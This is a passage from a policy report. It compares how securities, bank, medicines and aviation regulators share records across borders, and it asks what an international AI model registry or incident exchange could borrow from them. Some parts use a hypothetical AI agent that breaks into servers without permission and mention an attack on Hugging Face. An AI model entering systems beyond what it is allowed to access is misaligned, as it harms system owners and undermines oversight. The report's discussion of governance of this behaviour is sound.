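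Brokers in different countries have to keep broadly similar records of a trade, and IOSCO checks that they do. AI laws don't require a common set of records. The European documentation includes a model's compute and architecture, while the American state laws don't require an incident report to name the model. Many requests would therefore fail because the foreign authority never collected the information.

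Few AI authorities would pass IOSCO's screening. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel companies to produce anything. California can compel reports, but its law does not list foreign authorities among the recipients. The EU's AI Office has strong powers and a legal gateway, but it would probably fail the question about whether it can help a foreign authority when it has no interest of its own in the matter, because it may request information only to check compliance with EU law. On IOSCO's model, all three would go on the equivalent of Appendix B with a list of changes to make, though the AI Office's list might contain only one.

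Reciprocity is also much weaker for frontier AI. Almost every country has a stock market or a bank through which someone might commit fraud, so a securities regulator that helps another will later want help itself. But most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so countries that only use the models have less to offer in return, although they do have reports of what the models did there, as Australia had after the Medicare breach.

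This imbalance also affects whether a group can punish its members. The Egmont Group could manage without Nigeria when it suspended the country for fifteen months, but a group that exchanged AI records could hardly suspend the United States, because it would lose most of the useful records.

### Which AI information resembles a lead

A near miss, a strange test result or an employee's tip is more like a report to an FIU. It may seem insignificant until it is compared with a similar report from another country. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, just as an FIU might rate a single odd transfer. If authorities waited for proof before sharing such reports, they would share very few, so the Egmont approach of sending suspicions early and restricting their use suits these reports better.

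AI developers mostly report on themselves, unlike banks, which report on their customers and can expect trouble if they stay silent and the police find out. Developers therefore have a reason to decide that an incident is not worth mentioning. An exchange modelled on the Egmont Group would work much better if it also received reports from cloud companies, victims and outside testers.

Information about frontier models is also harder to keep confidential than financial intelligence. A financial intelligence unit can describe a suspicious pattern without identifying anyone, because millions of people have bank accounts. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so even a vague description of an incident may identify the developer. Leaks can also help attackers, for example by revealing a jailbreak, whereas a leaked report about a bank transfer may ruin an innocent person's reputation.

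Egmont's response time would be much too long for dealing with an AI agent that is still running. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and a reply that took the full 30 business days would have arrived more than a month after it ended. Egmont's urgent procedure would help, but only an authority that already suspected something could use it.

An AI warning also has to reach more people than most financial leads. An FIU can do useful work by quietly telling one prosecutor, but a warning that a model breaks into servers does little good until the people who run the servers hear about it, and each of them would need the sender's permission to pass it on. Egmont's rule that silence counts as consent applies only to replies, because it depends on the authorities named in the request. An unprompted warning has no request, so the sender would have to state in the message who may see it.

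## Bank supervisors: a common identifier and pooled data

Unlike securities regulators and financial intelligence units, bank supervisors pool figures on the largest banks every month, whether or not anything looks wrong. They do this through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The arrangement grew out of the failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, when no authority could quickly add up what the world's banks stood to lose.

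### Who was exposed to Lehman

Lehman was a group of 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries, according to the *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks. Staff could carry out a trade in one entity and book it in another, and the lines of business did not necessarily match the legal entities.

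This mattered because a creditor has a claim on one entity, not on the whole Lehman group. The London investment firm relied on the holding company in New York for cash, and lost that source when the holding company filed for bankruptcy. The American broker-dealer could still borrow from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which gave it time to sell part of its business. Two banks owed the same amount by different Lehman entities could therefore face very different losses.

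During the 2008 financial crisis, each supervisor knew its own banks' exposures, but nobody knew the total. In *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, Hsu (2023) recalled supervisors "scrambling" to identify and measure banks' shared exposures to Lehman and the insurer AIG. Hsu was acting head of a US bank regulator when he gave the speech and had worked at the US securities regulator before the crisis.

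Even a supervisor with every bank's records would have struggled to combine them, because banks had no common way to name a company. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, gives the example of J.P. Morgan in *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012). The bank might appear in records as "Morgan", "JPM" or three variants of its full name, and a computer could treat these as five different companies.

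Because this data was missing, authorities had to make decisions about Lehman without knowing which other banks might fail next. Having it might not have changed the outcome, though. The FSB admitted in *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011) that it was impossible to know whether authorities would have acted differently with the data. No single American agency had the power to wind up all of Lehman's significant entities.

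### A code for every legal entity

The financial industry had tried several times to agree on a common code for identifying companies. Each firm preferred its own system, and the first to adopt a new one would gain little until others joined. In 2012, the FSB therefore recommended a public scheme, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), and suggested that regulators might have to make companies use it.

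An LEI has 20 letters and digits, the last two of which help catch typing errors. It links to a public record, free to read, that gives the entity's official name, its headquarters and legal addresses, its entry in the business register if it has one, and the dates of issue, last update and expiry. The entity pays a fee, which the FSB wanted to keep modest.

A committee of public authorities oversees the system. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation, runs the central operations and applies common standards. Local issuers check an applicant's details, issue its code and maintain its record. There were 39 issuers in April 2026, according to GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report April 2026* (2026).

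In Lehman's case, names and addresses would not have been enough, because a supervisor also had to know which entities belonged to the group. The FSB called ownership data essential but left it out of the initial record, partly because some countries' confidentiality laws restricted it. Entities now report their direct and ultimate parents, or give a reason for not doing so. Anyone reconstructing a group from these records will therefore miss members that have no code or don't disclose their parent.

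Each entity may have only one LEI. The FSB warned that duplicates would quickly destroy confidence in the system, so GLEIF runs eight automated checks for uniqueness. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026) gives an average of 62 failures of these checks, in a system of 3,390,204 records. The checks can miss a company that has registered twice with sufficiently different details. Anyone who spots a duplicate or an error can challenge the record through GLEIF, and the issuer responsible must then investigate.

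### Why a third of the records have lapsed

The entity and its issuer are supposed to recheck the record once a year, according to GLEIF's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Business Report* (2026). If the entity doesn't renew, the record lapses. The code still identifies the same company and the old details remain visible, but nobody has recently confirmed them.

Of all the legal entity identifier records ever issued, 35% (1,187,480) had lapsed by July 2026, almost the same share as in April. The overall renewal rate in the second quarter was only 57.1%, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026).

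This is easy to miss in the headline figures. GLEIF (2026) announced over 3.1 million "active" LEIs, but that count includes every code whose owner has not ceased operations. Only about 257,000 records are excluded, so most of the lapsed ones must be included. GLEIF also scored the system at least 99.98% on every measure of data quality in July. Those tests evidently don't treat a lapse as an error, so a record can be complete, unique and correctly formatted but several years out of date.

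A lapsed record may still be accurate if the company hasn't moved, changed its name or come under a new parent. But users can't tell without checking elsewhere, which the system was meant to spare them.

Many companies probably get an LEI for one transaction and see no reason to pay again. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that adoption had been most successful where regulators required the code, but requiring a company to get a code doesn't necessarily make it keep the record current. In India, borrowers with a total exposure of at least 100 million rupees need an LEI before a bank can renew or increase their credit (GLEIF, 2024). Companies keep going back to their banks, so this rule gives them a recurring reason to renew the code. India was among the five countries with the highest renewal rates in the second quarter of 2026. The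 link is plausible but unproven, since the other four, Finland, Germany, Japan and Liechtenstein, may have had other reasons for their high rates.

Records in a model registry would go out of date in the same way. McKernon and colleagues proposed a ban on using unregistered models, which would give a developer good reason to keep a model's record current while it has customers for the model. The developer would have much less reason to do so once it stopped selling the model, although other people may still be running copies.

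### The International Data Hub

Common codes let supervisors combine banks' figures, but someone still has to collect the figures. Hsu traced the idea to a simple table that American officials drew up in the mid-2000s, when large banks were buying highly rated debt, insuring it against default and treating the small profit as free of risk. The table had a row for each bank and a column for each insurer, showing how much cover each bank had bought from each insurer. No individual bank's risk reports had looked alarming, but the totals showed how heavily the banks relied on the same few insurers.

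In late 2008, supervisors from several countries began collecting similar figures on banks' largest exposures. The BIS took over this work in March 2013 and called it the International Data Hub. Its data cover three subjects. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung, 2013) gives the initial frequencies shown in the table, and *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation* (Tracy, 2016) gives the funding details.

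| Subject | What each bank reports | Planned frequency and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Its 50 largest exposures to other companies, by instrument and currency | Weekly or monthly, after 3 days |
| Funding | Its largest sources of funding, in two groups of 20 | Not yet settled in 2013 |
| Balance sheet | Assets and liabilities by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | Quarterly, after 8 to 10 weeks |

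By 2023, the hub's datasets were monthly and quarterly, according to Hsu. Thirty banks from 11 jurisdictions contributed to at least one of them, including 25 of the banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system, or more than 80% of that group.

Each home authority collects the figures from its own banks in a common format, checks them and sends them to the hub at the BIS. The hub runs further checks, combines the figures and sends standard reports back to the authorities. These reports name the banks, so a Dutch supervisor, for example, could see that a French and a Japanese bank had both lent heavily to the same American company.

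According to the BIS, the confidential reports go only to designated staff at supervisory authorities in the reporting banks' home jurisdictions. Staff at some international institutions occasionally receive special reports, but only in aggregated form and with the approval of all these authorities. An authority that wants more than the standard reports needs written consent from the home authorities concerned.

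These rules come from a memorandum of understanding called the Multilateral Framework. It restricts use of the information to purposes such as supervising banks and monitoring financial stability. Oung lists reciprocity among its controls, and in practice the reports go only to the authorities whose banks supply the data. A governance group, in which each jurisdiction has one vote, oversees compliance and decides unanimously.

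The hub shares confidential reports only among the reporting banks' home authorities, so a host country that is home to none of these banks gets none, even if its citizens depend heavily on one of them.

### What it took to negotiate

The G20 governments asked for better data in November 2009. The FSB consulted on a design in October 2011 and received 28 responses, nearly all from financial institutions and their associations. Collection began in March 2013, three years and four months after the G20's request (FSB 2013). The FSB planned to add funding data in 2015 (FSB 2014), with the detailed balance sheets due after 2017.

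Part of the delay was legal. Tissot and Bese Goksu explain in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that the authorities assessed one another's confidentiality rules before joining. These rules varied widely, and some figures that one country kept secret were public in the United States. A bank's report could also reveal the affairs of a customer that none of the participating authorities supervised. Some of the most important banks did not report because their home countries had not joined.

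Tissot and Bese Goksu, who worked at the BIS and the International Monetary Fund, thought the G20's explicit request had been essential. They also saw sharing as a way to build trust, in which each step had to succeed before the next. The early steps were relatively easy because the hub started with exposure data that supervisors were already exchanging and banking statistics that the BIS already used. AI authorities have almost no such data to start from.

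### Whether the hub has worked

The clearest public example of success dates from 2011, just before the hub opened, when authorities feared that Greece would default and that the crisis would spread to other euro countries and their banks. Hsu said the supervisors' joint report was the only way to see all the exposures to those governments and banks. His agency helps run the hub, and he was speaking at its anniversary, so his remark is evidence that officials valued the data, not that it prevented a loss.

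Tracy, who worked on the project at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was more cautious in 2016. He asked whether the hub would change policy or supervision and answered "Hard to say", though he believed it would. No public account appears to identify a decision that a hub report changed. Confidentiality would hide such decisions, so there may be many, but outsiders cannot count them.

The hub also depends on each bank's ability to combine its own risk data, because reliable totals for thirty banks are difficult to produce if some of those banks can't reliably produce their own. A Basel Committee review of 31 large banks, reprinted in Finextra's *Banks still lagging in meeting risk data aggregation and reporting principles*, found them behind schedule in meeting the principles for combining this data, seven years after the expected date of compliance.

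Supervisors can catch some errors by comparing both sides of a loan. If one bank reports a large exposure to another, the borrower may report the lender as a major source of funding. The figures won't match exactly, because banks report exposures at market value and funding at face value. The smaller bank may also not appear on the larger bank's list. A large discrepancy would still be worth asking about.

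### Supervisory colleges and bad news

Home and host authorities discuss their doubts about an international bank's management or plans, which a table of exposures can't convey, in a standing group for that bank called a supervisory college. Basel Committee (2015) describes the college's purpose as giving members a fuller understanding of the bank's risks, both worldwide and in its main markets.

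Host authorities have long complained that home authorities withhold bad news. A home authority can have a strong reason to do so. If it tells a dozen host authorities that a bank is running short of cash, each may freeze the bank's local assets to protect local depositors. This practice, called ring-fencing, can bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived. Hosts know about this incentive to withhold bad news, so they have reason to doubt any reassurance they receive.

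The failure of the Icelandic bank Kaupthing shows how badly information sharing between supervisors can go. Kaupthing operated in 13 jurisdictions and made about 70% of its operating profits outside Iceland. On 8 October 2008, Iceland's supervisor told its German counterpart, BaFin, that Kaupthing would give its German branch enough cash to cover all deposits. The next day, the Icelandic supervisor took control of the bank, and BaFin stopped the branch's payments.

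The Icelandic officials may have believed what they said, and the Basel Committee concluded that Iceland's banks had become too big for the country to supervise effectively or rescue. Either way, BaFin received a false assurance on the last day when the truth would have been useful.

Britain was better placed because Kaupthing's British business was a separate company under British supervision. The British authority could therefore act on its own information without relying on Iceland's. It had been watching the company more and more closely, and on 8 October it decided that the company no longer met the conditions for operating as a bank. The government transferred the company's internet deposits to another bank the same day.

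Supervisors can share information candidly and still disagree. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors of Fortis had exchanged information for years, but in 2008 they judged the bank's condition and the urgency of the problem differently, and Fortis was broken up along national lines. Dexia, another cross-border bank, did better at first. Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed its borrowing, with shares of 60.5%, 36.5% and 3% respectively. Because the governments had agreed on these shares, none of them had much to gain from hiding a problem from the others.

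These cases predate the Basel Committee's principles for colleges, published in 2010 and revised in 2014. According to the committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), information-sharing was still one of three main difficulties in 2015 but had since improved, as had joint risk assessment and crisis preparation. Legal limits, a shortage of supervisors' time, and differences in what home and host authorities expected of each other remained. The committee was judging its own members' work, and it is hard to test how candid supervisors in a college are with each other until a bank is in trouble.

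### How far the banking model suits AI

The small number of frontier developers is the best argument for an AI hub. The BIS handles data on thirty complicated banks, so doing the same for a dozen AI companies should be feasible. Authorities could also use the LEI immediately to identify developers and, where the data exist, their parent companies. They would need a separate code for models, because there is no equivalent of a company register to establish when a modified model becomes a new one.

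Regulators could also follow banking practice in choosing which companies to cover. The Basel Committee compares large banks each year on their size, global activity, complexity, links with other institutions and how hard they would be to replace. A similar comparison would stay current as AI advances better than a fixed compute threshold would, because it measures each company against its current rivals. Its weakness is that one company's error would affect every other company's score. The Basel Committee notes that when a bank in the main sample corrects its data, the scores of all the other banks change.

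Deciding what the companies would report is much harder. Banks' exposures are sums of money, so supervisors can add them into a meaningful total. Compute can be added up too, but the total is a poor measure of danger. Test results can be combined only if the testers used the same tasks and settings, which the British and American institutes did not do when they tested o1. A hub could realistically begin with models' identities, their parent models, dates and compute, then add incidents once countries agree on how to define them.

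Much as a lender's figures can be compared with a borrower's, an authority could check a developer's compute figure against the amount of computing its cloud provider sold it. This wouldn't work for a company that trains models in its own data centres, and a cloud provider may not know which of a customer's models used the chips.

Membership would be a greater obstacle, because reciprocity is much weaker in AI. If an AI hub followed the bank hub's rules, its main members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and most of the forty countries that bought the hypothetical model would receive nothing.

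Host countries can still offer useful information, because they can find out which of their banks, hospitals and power companies use which model. If each country added a row to a table like the one the American officials drew up, the column totals would show how many essential services a fault in one model could disrupt. No developer's home authority has that information for the whole world. The figures would be incomplete, because some users don't know which model is inside the product they bought, but host countries would at least have a reason to ask.

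A hub of this kind would help authorities prepare for an incident more than respond to one. Even a three-day delay would have been too long during the attack on Hugging Face. For urgent matters, a developer's home and host authorities would need something closer to a college, where they would face the same conflict of interest. A home authority might hesitate to tell forty countries that a leading national company's model was dangerous if it expected them to ban the model. Host authorities would therefore be safer if they had their own power to question the developer, as Britain had over Kaupthing's subsidiary.

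However, the home authority would have a weaker excuse for silence than a bank supervisor, who could cause a run that destroys a bank by revealing that it is in trouble. A warning that a model breaks into servers gives their owners a chance to protect them, and it doesn't make the model more dangerous provided that it leaves out how to exploit the model.

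## Regulators of medicines and aircraft: shared files and reliance

A bank supervisor in a host country often has to trust the home authority because it has no other source of information. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have gone further by agreeing in advance to use one another's work in place of some of their own. They do this partly because they can't inspect everything themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made 621 inspections of foreign drug factories in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. About 2,760 foreign factories were subject to inspection, so at that rate the FDA would need more than four years to visit each one once.

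### Inspection reports with the trade secrets removed

A report on a drug factory can describe how the company makes its product in enough detail to help a competitor. The FDA and the EU have had arrangements to exchange confidential information since 2003. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, that until 2017 the FDA removed trade secrets from what it sent.

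American law limited what the FDA could share, even though the Europeans had promised secrecy. In a letter of June 2005, reproduced in the European Commission's *DG SANCO Europe* (2005), the Commission's health department undertook to consult the FDA whenever a third party asked for confidential information that the FDA had supplied. But the FDA's own rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), did not authorise it to give foreign officials trade secrets about manufacturing methods, except for visiting scientists who needed them for a joint review or training at the FDA. These scientists could therefore read passages that the FDA had to black out in the copy it sent to Europe.

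In February 2012, an FDA official named Beckerman asked Congress to change this. He said the FDA wanted to share information about manufacturing processes, not "the secret formula for Coke", according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Trade secret changes critical to regulatory sharing, FDA says* (2012). The FDA hoped sharing would spare regulators from duplicating one another's work.

### The legal gateway of 2012

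Congress agreed that July. Under the amended law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA may give trade secrets to a foreign government if it meets two conditions beforehand:

1. The head of the FDA certifies that the government has the legal authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. Nobody else at the FDA can sign this.
2. The government promises in writing to keep the information secret unless the company concerned permits disclosure or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.

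Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets only in certain circumstances. It can send information from a factory inspection if the foreign government could have obtained it lawfully by other means and will use it only for civil regulation. If the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug could well cause death or serious harm, it can also send information as part of an investigation or to warn the other government that it may need to investigate. It can send this warning even if the other government could not have obtained the information itself.

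This distinction would suit AI. A country with no power to demand a developer's documents would not qualify for routine copies of the file, but it could still receive an urgent warning that included secret details. It would need to complete the paperwork beforehand, as under the EU's AI Act.

The 2012 law also protects information that foreign governments send to the United States. The FDA can withhold certain information about drugs from people who request it under freedom-of-information law if a foreign government supplied it voluntarily and in confidence under a written agreement. This protection lasts for as long as the agreement specifies, or 36 months if it specifies no period. Other protections for trade secrets continue after that. The FDA can't use the provision to keep information from Congress or to defy a court order.

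The FDA and the EU took another five years to use the new power. EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* dates the European commitment to 23 August 2017 and explains that the FDA can now share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. The text the FDA published covers medicines before and after they reach the market and creates no legal rights or obligations. The Commission and the EMA promise to use every appropriate exception in EU law to refuse requests for disclosure. If a court or parliament demands the information, they will ask that body for permission to tell the FDA.

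Under the commitment, as under IOSCO's memorandum, the sender gives some of its consent in advance. The Commission and the EMA may pass trade secrets to a medicines regulator in an EU country once that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA. They must keep the FDA informed but do not need its permission for each document. A similar list of approved recipients would help an AI regulator that has to warn several others on the same day.

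### From shared reports to mutual recognition

A regulator that receives a full inspection report still has to decide how much weight to give it. The United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's drug inspections in 1998, but never fully carried out the agreement. They amended it in 2017, and this time each side examined the other's inspectors first.

The FDA decided whether to accept each EU member state separately, because each runs its own inspectorate. From 2014, it sent staff to watch EU officials audit all 28 inspectorates, including inspections of factories. The audits used 78 indicators, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023). The FDA then made its own assessment of each authority's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, sample reports and training records. An inspectorate could follow different procedures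 from the FDA's, but it needed trained staff, enough money and the power to act against bad drugs.

The first inspectorates qualified on 1 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. Even two rich partners with broadly similar standards needed nearly five years to approve each other's inspections of ordinary human medicines. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) records that veterinary medicines followed on 29 May 2026. Human vaccines and medicines made from human plasma remain outside the working agreement.

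The agreement has saved the FDA a lot of travel. The figures below come from GAO, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), and the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for 2025. Abdoo was the FDA official in charge of global policy.

| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 to December 2019 | 157 | Inspections in the EU that the FDA deferred after reading European information |
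| Fiscal year 2019 | About 100 | FDA inspections replaced by reports on factories in the European inspectors' own countries |
| Fiscal year 2020 | Over 160 | The same |
| Fiscal year 2023 | Almost 200 | The same |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 392 | Routine foreign inspections that the FDA recognised, 368 of them listed under the EU |

The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added. The 2025 figure is not a count of avoided inspections, because the FDA would probably not have visited all of those factories that year.

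Reliance saves the FDA the least work in India and China, where it might need the help most. The two countries have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that make drugs for the American market, but the FDA recognised no inspections there in 2025. European inspectors do visit both countries. Their reports from outside Europe replaced about 30 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2021 but fewer than five in 2023, because European regulators had cut back travel.

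It is unclear whether the agreement has made medicines safer. Abdoo acknowledged that a committee of the US National Academies had found a "surprising lack of data" on how well such agreements work, and he wanted more than the operational figures that the FDA and the EU were collecting. When the FDA skips an inspection, it shows that it trusts the European inspectors, but not that the trust is deserved. To test that, the FDA would have to send its own inspectors to a random sample of the factories and compare their findings with those of the European inspectors.

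The FDA limits the risk by using the European inspectors' factual findings but deciding for itself how to respond. If a French inspector finds a contaminated production line, France and the United States can respond differently. Either side can inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time. The FDA may do so when a confidential informant raises a concern or when it expects to go to court. European reports are sometimes unsuitable for the FDA's purposes. For example, the United States regulates sunscreen as a drug, while European regulators treat it as a cosmetic.

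The FDA has to judge reports from regulators outside these agreements one by one. One of these regulators lawfully sent a three-page report, but it contained too little detail for the FDA to use.

### Alerts about medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has a system for regulators to alert one another to pacemakers, artificial hips, laboratory tests and other medical devices that may have problems. Inspection reports, by contrast, mostly concern products that are fine. IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025) sets out when an authority should send an alert and who may see it.

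The system is for serious concerns that have not yet led to a recall or another correction by the manufacturer. An authority can send an alert in three situations:

- An event has led, or is highly likely to lead, to an unexpected and serious threat to public health. Somebody has died or suffered serious injury, or could do so if the event happened again.
- A problem is significantly more frequent than the manufacturer's file indicates, or than it is with similar devices, and the threat to public health is serious.
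- The authority wants to share or request information about a serious threat that may affect other countries. This can include major weaknesses in how a manufacturer controls quality.

One of IMDRF's examples is an HIV test that can give infected people a negative result. The device's own checks don't detect the fault, and some countries use the test to screen donated blood. A regulator that learned of the fault should tell foreign regulators without waiting to be asked.

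The sender marks each alert as confidential or non-confidential. It sends confidential alerts directly, and only to members with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. The secretariat, which a member authority runs for three to five years at a time, sends non-confidential alerts to all members. Neither kind is public. A recipient may use an alert to assess the risk in its own country but needs the sender's explicit authorisation to release any of it. The system therefore gives regulators time to investigate, but doctors and patients may hear nothing in the meantime.

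Unlike a securities regulator making an IOSCO request, a device regulator that receives an alert can learn of a problem with a product it had no reason to suspect. An alert can also serve as a request, with numbered questions and a deadline for answers. For example, a regulator that sees an unusual number of blood clots in patients with one model of heart pump can ask all the members at once whether they have seen the same thing. It then sends them all a summary of the replies.

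The form would be useful for AI with few changes. It has fields for the product's model number, its unique device identifier, and the names under which it is sold in other countries. The sender also explains why others should know and states whether the investigation is complete. These details would have helped in the hypothetical case, where the bank's supervisor knew only the smaller product's name.

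The criteria would need more work. IMDRF includes near incidents but advises against alerts about single incidents unless they clearly matter for public health. A home authority could read this as a reason not to send an alert about the first server incident. But copies of a model tend to share weaknesses, much as devices from one faulty batch do, so a single incident can be a good reason to warn every country where people use the model or a derivative.

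Some of IMDRF's other rules are too slow for an AI agent that is still running. They set no fixed deadline for sending an alert. A recipient may not contact the manufacturer without the sender's agreement, even about its own planned action. This protects the sender's investigation and prevents many regulators from contacting the same company, but it also lets the sender control how quickly others can act. The exchange runs on an email system, which may be adequate for a report about an artificial hip but would be a poor way to send a working jailbreak. IMDRF may later look into a more secure system.

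### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators rely on one another even more heavily. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new design, and other countries usually validate that certificate without repeating all the tests. The home authority for Boeing's aircraft is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. Boeing added software called MCAS so that the new plane would handle like the old ones, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA (2021) later listed safety issues that included the use of a single sensor and the software's ability to reset and push the nose down again.

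On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after take-off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The accidents killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

The FAA then commissioned an unusual review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Bellamy (2019) lists the foreign authorities as those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The review submitted its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, in October 2019. American and Chinese officials could therefore examine the same safety problem together, but only after it had led to two accidents.

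The reviewers concluded that the FAA could not judge how Boeing proposed to certify MCAS because of its "inadequate awareness" of what the software did and its "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. It had also let some Boeing employees approve design changes on its behalf, and the panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on them, Insurance Journal (2019) reports.

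The FAA had some information about MCAS, but the review found that it had gone in fragments to disconnected groups, which made the software's implications hard to recognise. The US transport department's inspector general later reported that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but important certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

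It is less clear what each foreign authority had been told. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from both pilots and regulators. The FAA itself lacked a complete analysis, so even a perfect legal gateway would have given foreign authorities only the same fragments. National approvals that rested on the FAA's work shared its mistakes, so they were not independent checks, though they may have looked like them.

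Foreign authorities became less willing to wait for the FAA. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, cleared it in January 2021, after its own design review and test flights. Canada also tested the aircraft and set some requirements of its own. EASA said it would also examine critical systems on other new American aircraft more closely.

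This independence delayed airlines in Europe by about ten weeks. The delay was probably worth it, since passengers and regulators had good reason to doubt the FAA's judgement. But EASA's review doesn't prove that it would have caught the fault with a similar review in 2017, because by 2020 everyone knew which software to examine.

### Using another authority's AI test report

In the hypothetical case, an AI institute in the developer's country tests the large model on 200 long tasks. The model never enters a server without permission, and the institute concludes that the risk is low. It sends its report to a host authority, which can use it in several ways.

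| What the authority does | Example from medicines or aviation | With the AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the file | The FDA reads a report from a regulator whose inspections it does not recognise | Learns the version, tasks, settings and results, but draws no conclusion yet |
| Accepts the facts and makes its own decision | The FDA uses a European inspection report under the mutual recognition agreement | Believes the 200 results but decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable |
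| Accepts the conclusion | An importing country validates the FAA's certificate | Treats the model as low-risk because the institute does |
| Checks independently | EASA reviews and flies the redesigned 737 MAX | Tests the product on sale with tasks of its own |

Accepting the facts is not the same as accepting the conclusion, as a simple calculation shows. Even if the model enters servers without permission in a small share of tasks, it might by luck never do so in 200 attempts. If p is the chance of an unauthorised entry in each task, the highest value reasonably compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) is:

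(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%

If the country's banks give the model 10,000 similar tasks a month, the report is consistent with up to about 150 unauthorised entries in that time. The institute may have been thinking of a research laboratory when it called the risk low. The host authority can trust all 200 results and still reach a different conclusion for its banks.

The host authority can also check the facts without repeating the whole test. Suppose the institute misread 20 of the 200 logs. If the host authority rereads 20 logs chosen at random, it has an 89% chance of picking at least one that the institute misread. The institute would have to share the logs, and the host authority would have to recognise the mistake, but rereading 20 logs takes much less work than another 200 runs. Assessing the inspectors in advance, as the FDA does, would help here too, though the indicators for AI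 testing would be harder to agree on than those for drug factories, because methods for testing agents are still developing.

Rereading logs would not reveal a behaviour that none of the 200 tasks could bring out, and it would not help if the developer had given the institute a different version from the one it sells. Even a joint test, such as those several AI institutes have already run, can miss the same problem if all the testers use the developer's description to decide what to look for. The host authority would do better to buy access to the product as an ordinary customer and write some tasks based on how its own banks use it.

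The host authority can't do this for a model in internal use. It has to rely on the home authority, so it should at least ask which facts the home authority checked and which it copied from the developer. If all of them were copied, the home authority's file only repeats the developer's own account.

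## A shared model record built from these cases

Regulators of finance, medicines and aircraft have all faced unchecked records, secrecy laws, misuse and leaks. The table compares their responses with the AI cases.

| Case | What is recorded | Who checks it | What permits sharing abroad | What limits use | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon registry (proposal) | Models above set thresholds | An unnamed assessor, for compute | Nothing specific | Approved officials of one government only | Fines and lost sales for the company |
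| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, though most documents stay with the developer | The AI Office, if it chooses | Article 78(5), after a confidentiality arrangement | The terms of that arrangement | Fines for the company |
| US state laws | Companies, incidents, summaries of internal use | Almost nobody; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Perhaps New York's law | Nothing binds a recipient abroad | Fines for the company |
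| China's filings | Services open to the public | Provincial and national offices | No known gateway | Officials' duty of secrecy | Domestic penalties |
| AI institutes | Test results | The testers | The developer's consent | The testing agreement | The developer may withhold its next model |
| OpenAI's notices of 2026 | Intrusions found in its own logs | Nobody outside | Nothing needed | Nothing general | No known penalty |
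| IOSCO | Evidence in single cases | The requesting regulator, then a court | National law, screened before signing | Purposes in the request | Peer review, naming, suspension |
| Egmont Group | Suspicions | Analysts | National law and membership rules | Agreed purpose and sender's consent | Compliance procedure, suspension |
| Legal Entity Identifier | Companies | Local issuers, once a year | Nothing needed, as it is public | Nothing | The record lapses |
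| BIS data hub | Large banks' exposures | Home authority, then the hub | National law and a memorandum | Supervision and financial stability | A governance group decides |
| Medicines and devices | Factory inspections, serious threats | Inspectors the other side has assessed | US law of 2012, written secrecy commitments | Regulation; no publication without consent | Each side can inspect for itself |
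| Aircraft | Certified designs | Home authority, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Agreements between authorities | Those agreements | Other countries ground and test the aircraft |

The most important difference is whether anyone can check the record against a second source. A bank supervisor can compare a lender's figures with the borrower's, and a drug inspector can visit the factory. Most AI records contain only what the developer wrote. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk when the home authority relies on the manufacturer and regulators elsewhere rely on the home authority.

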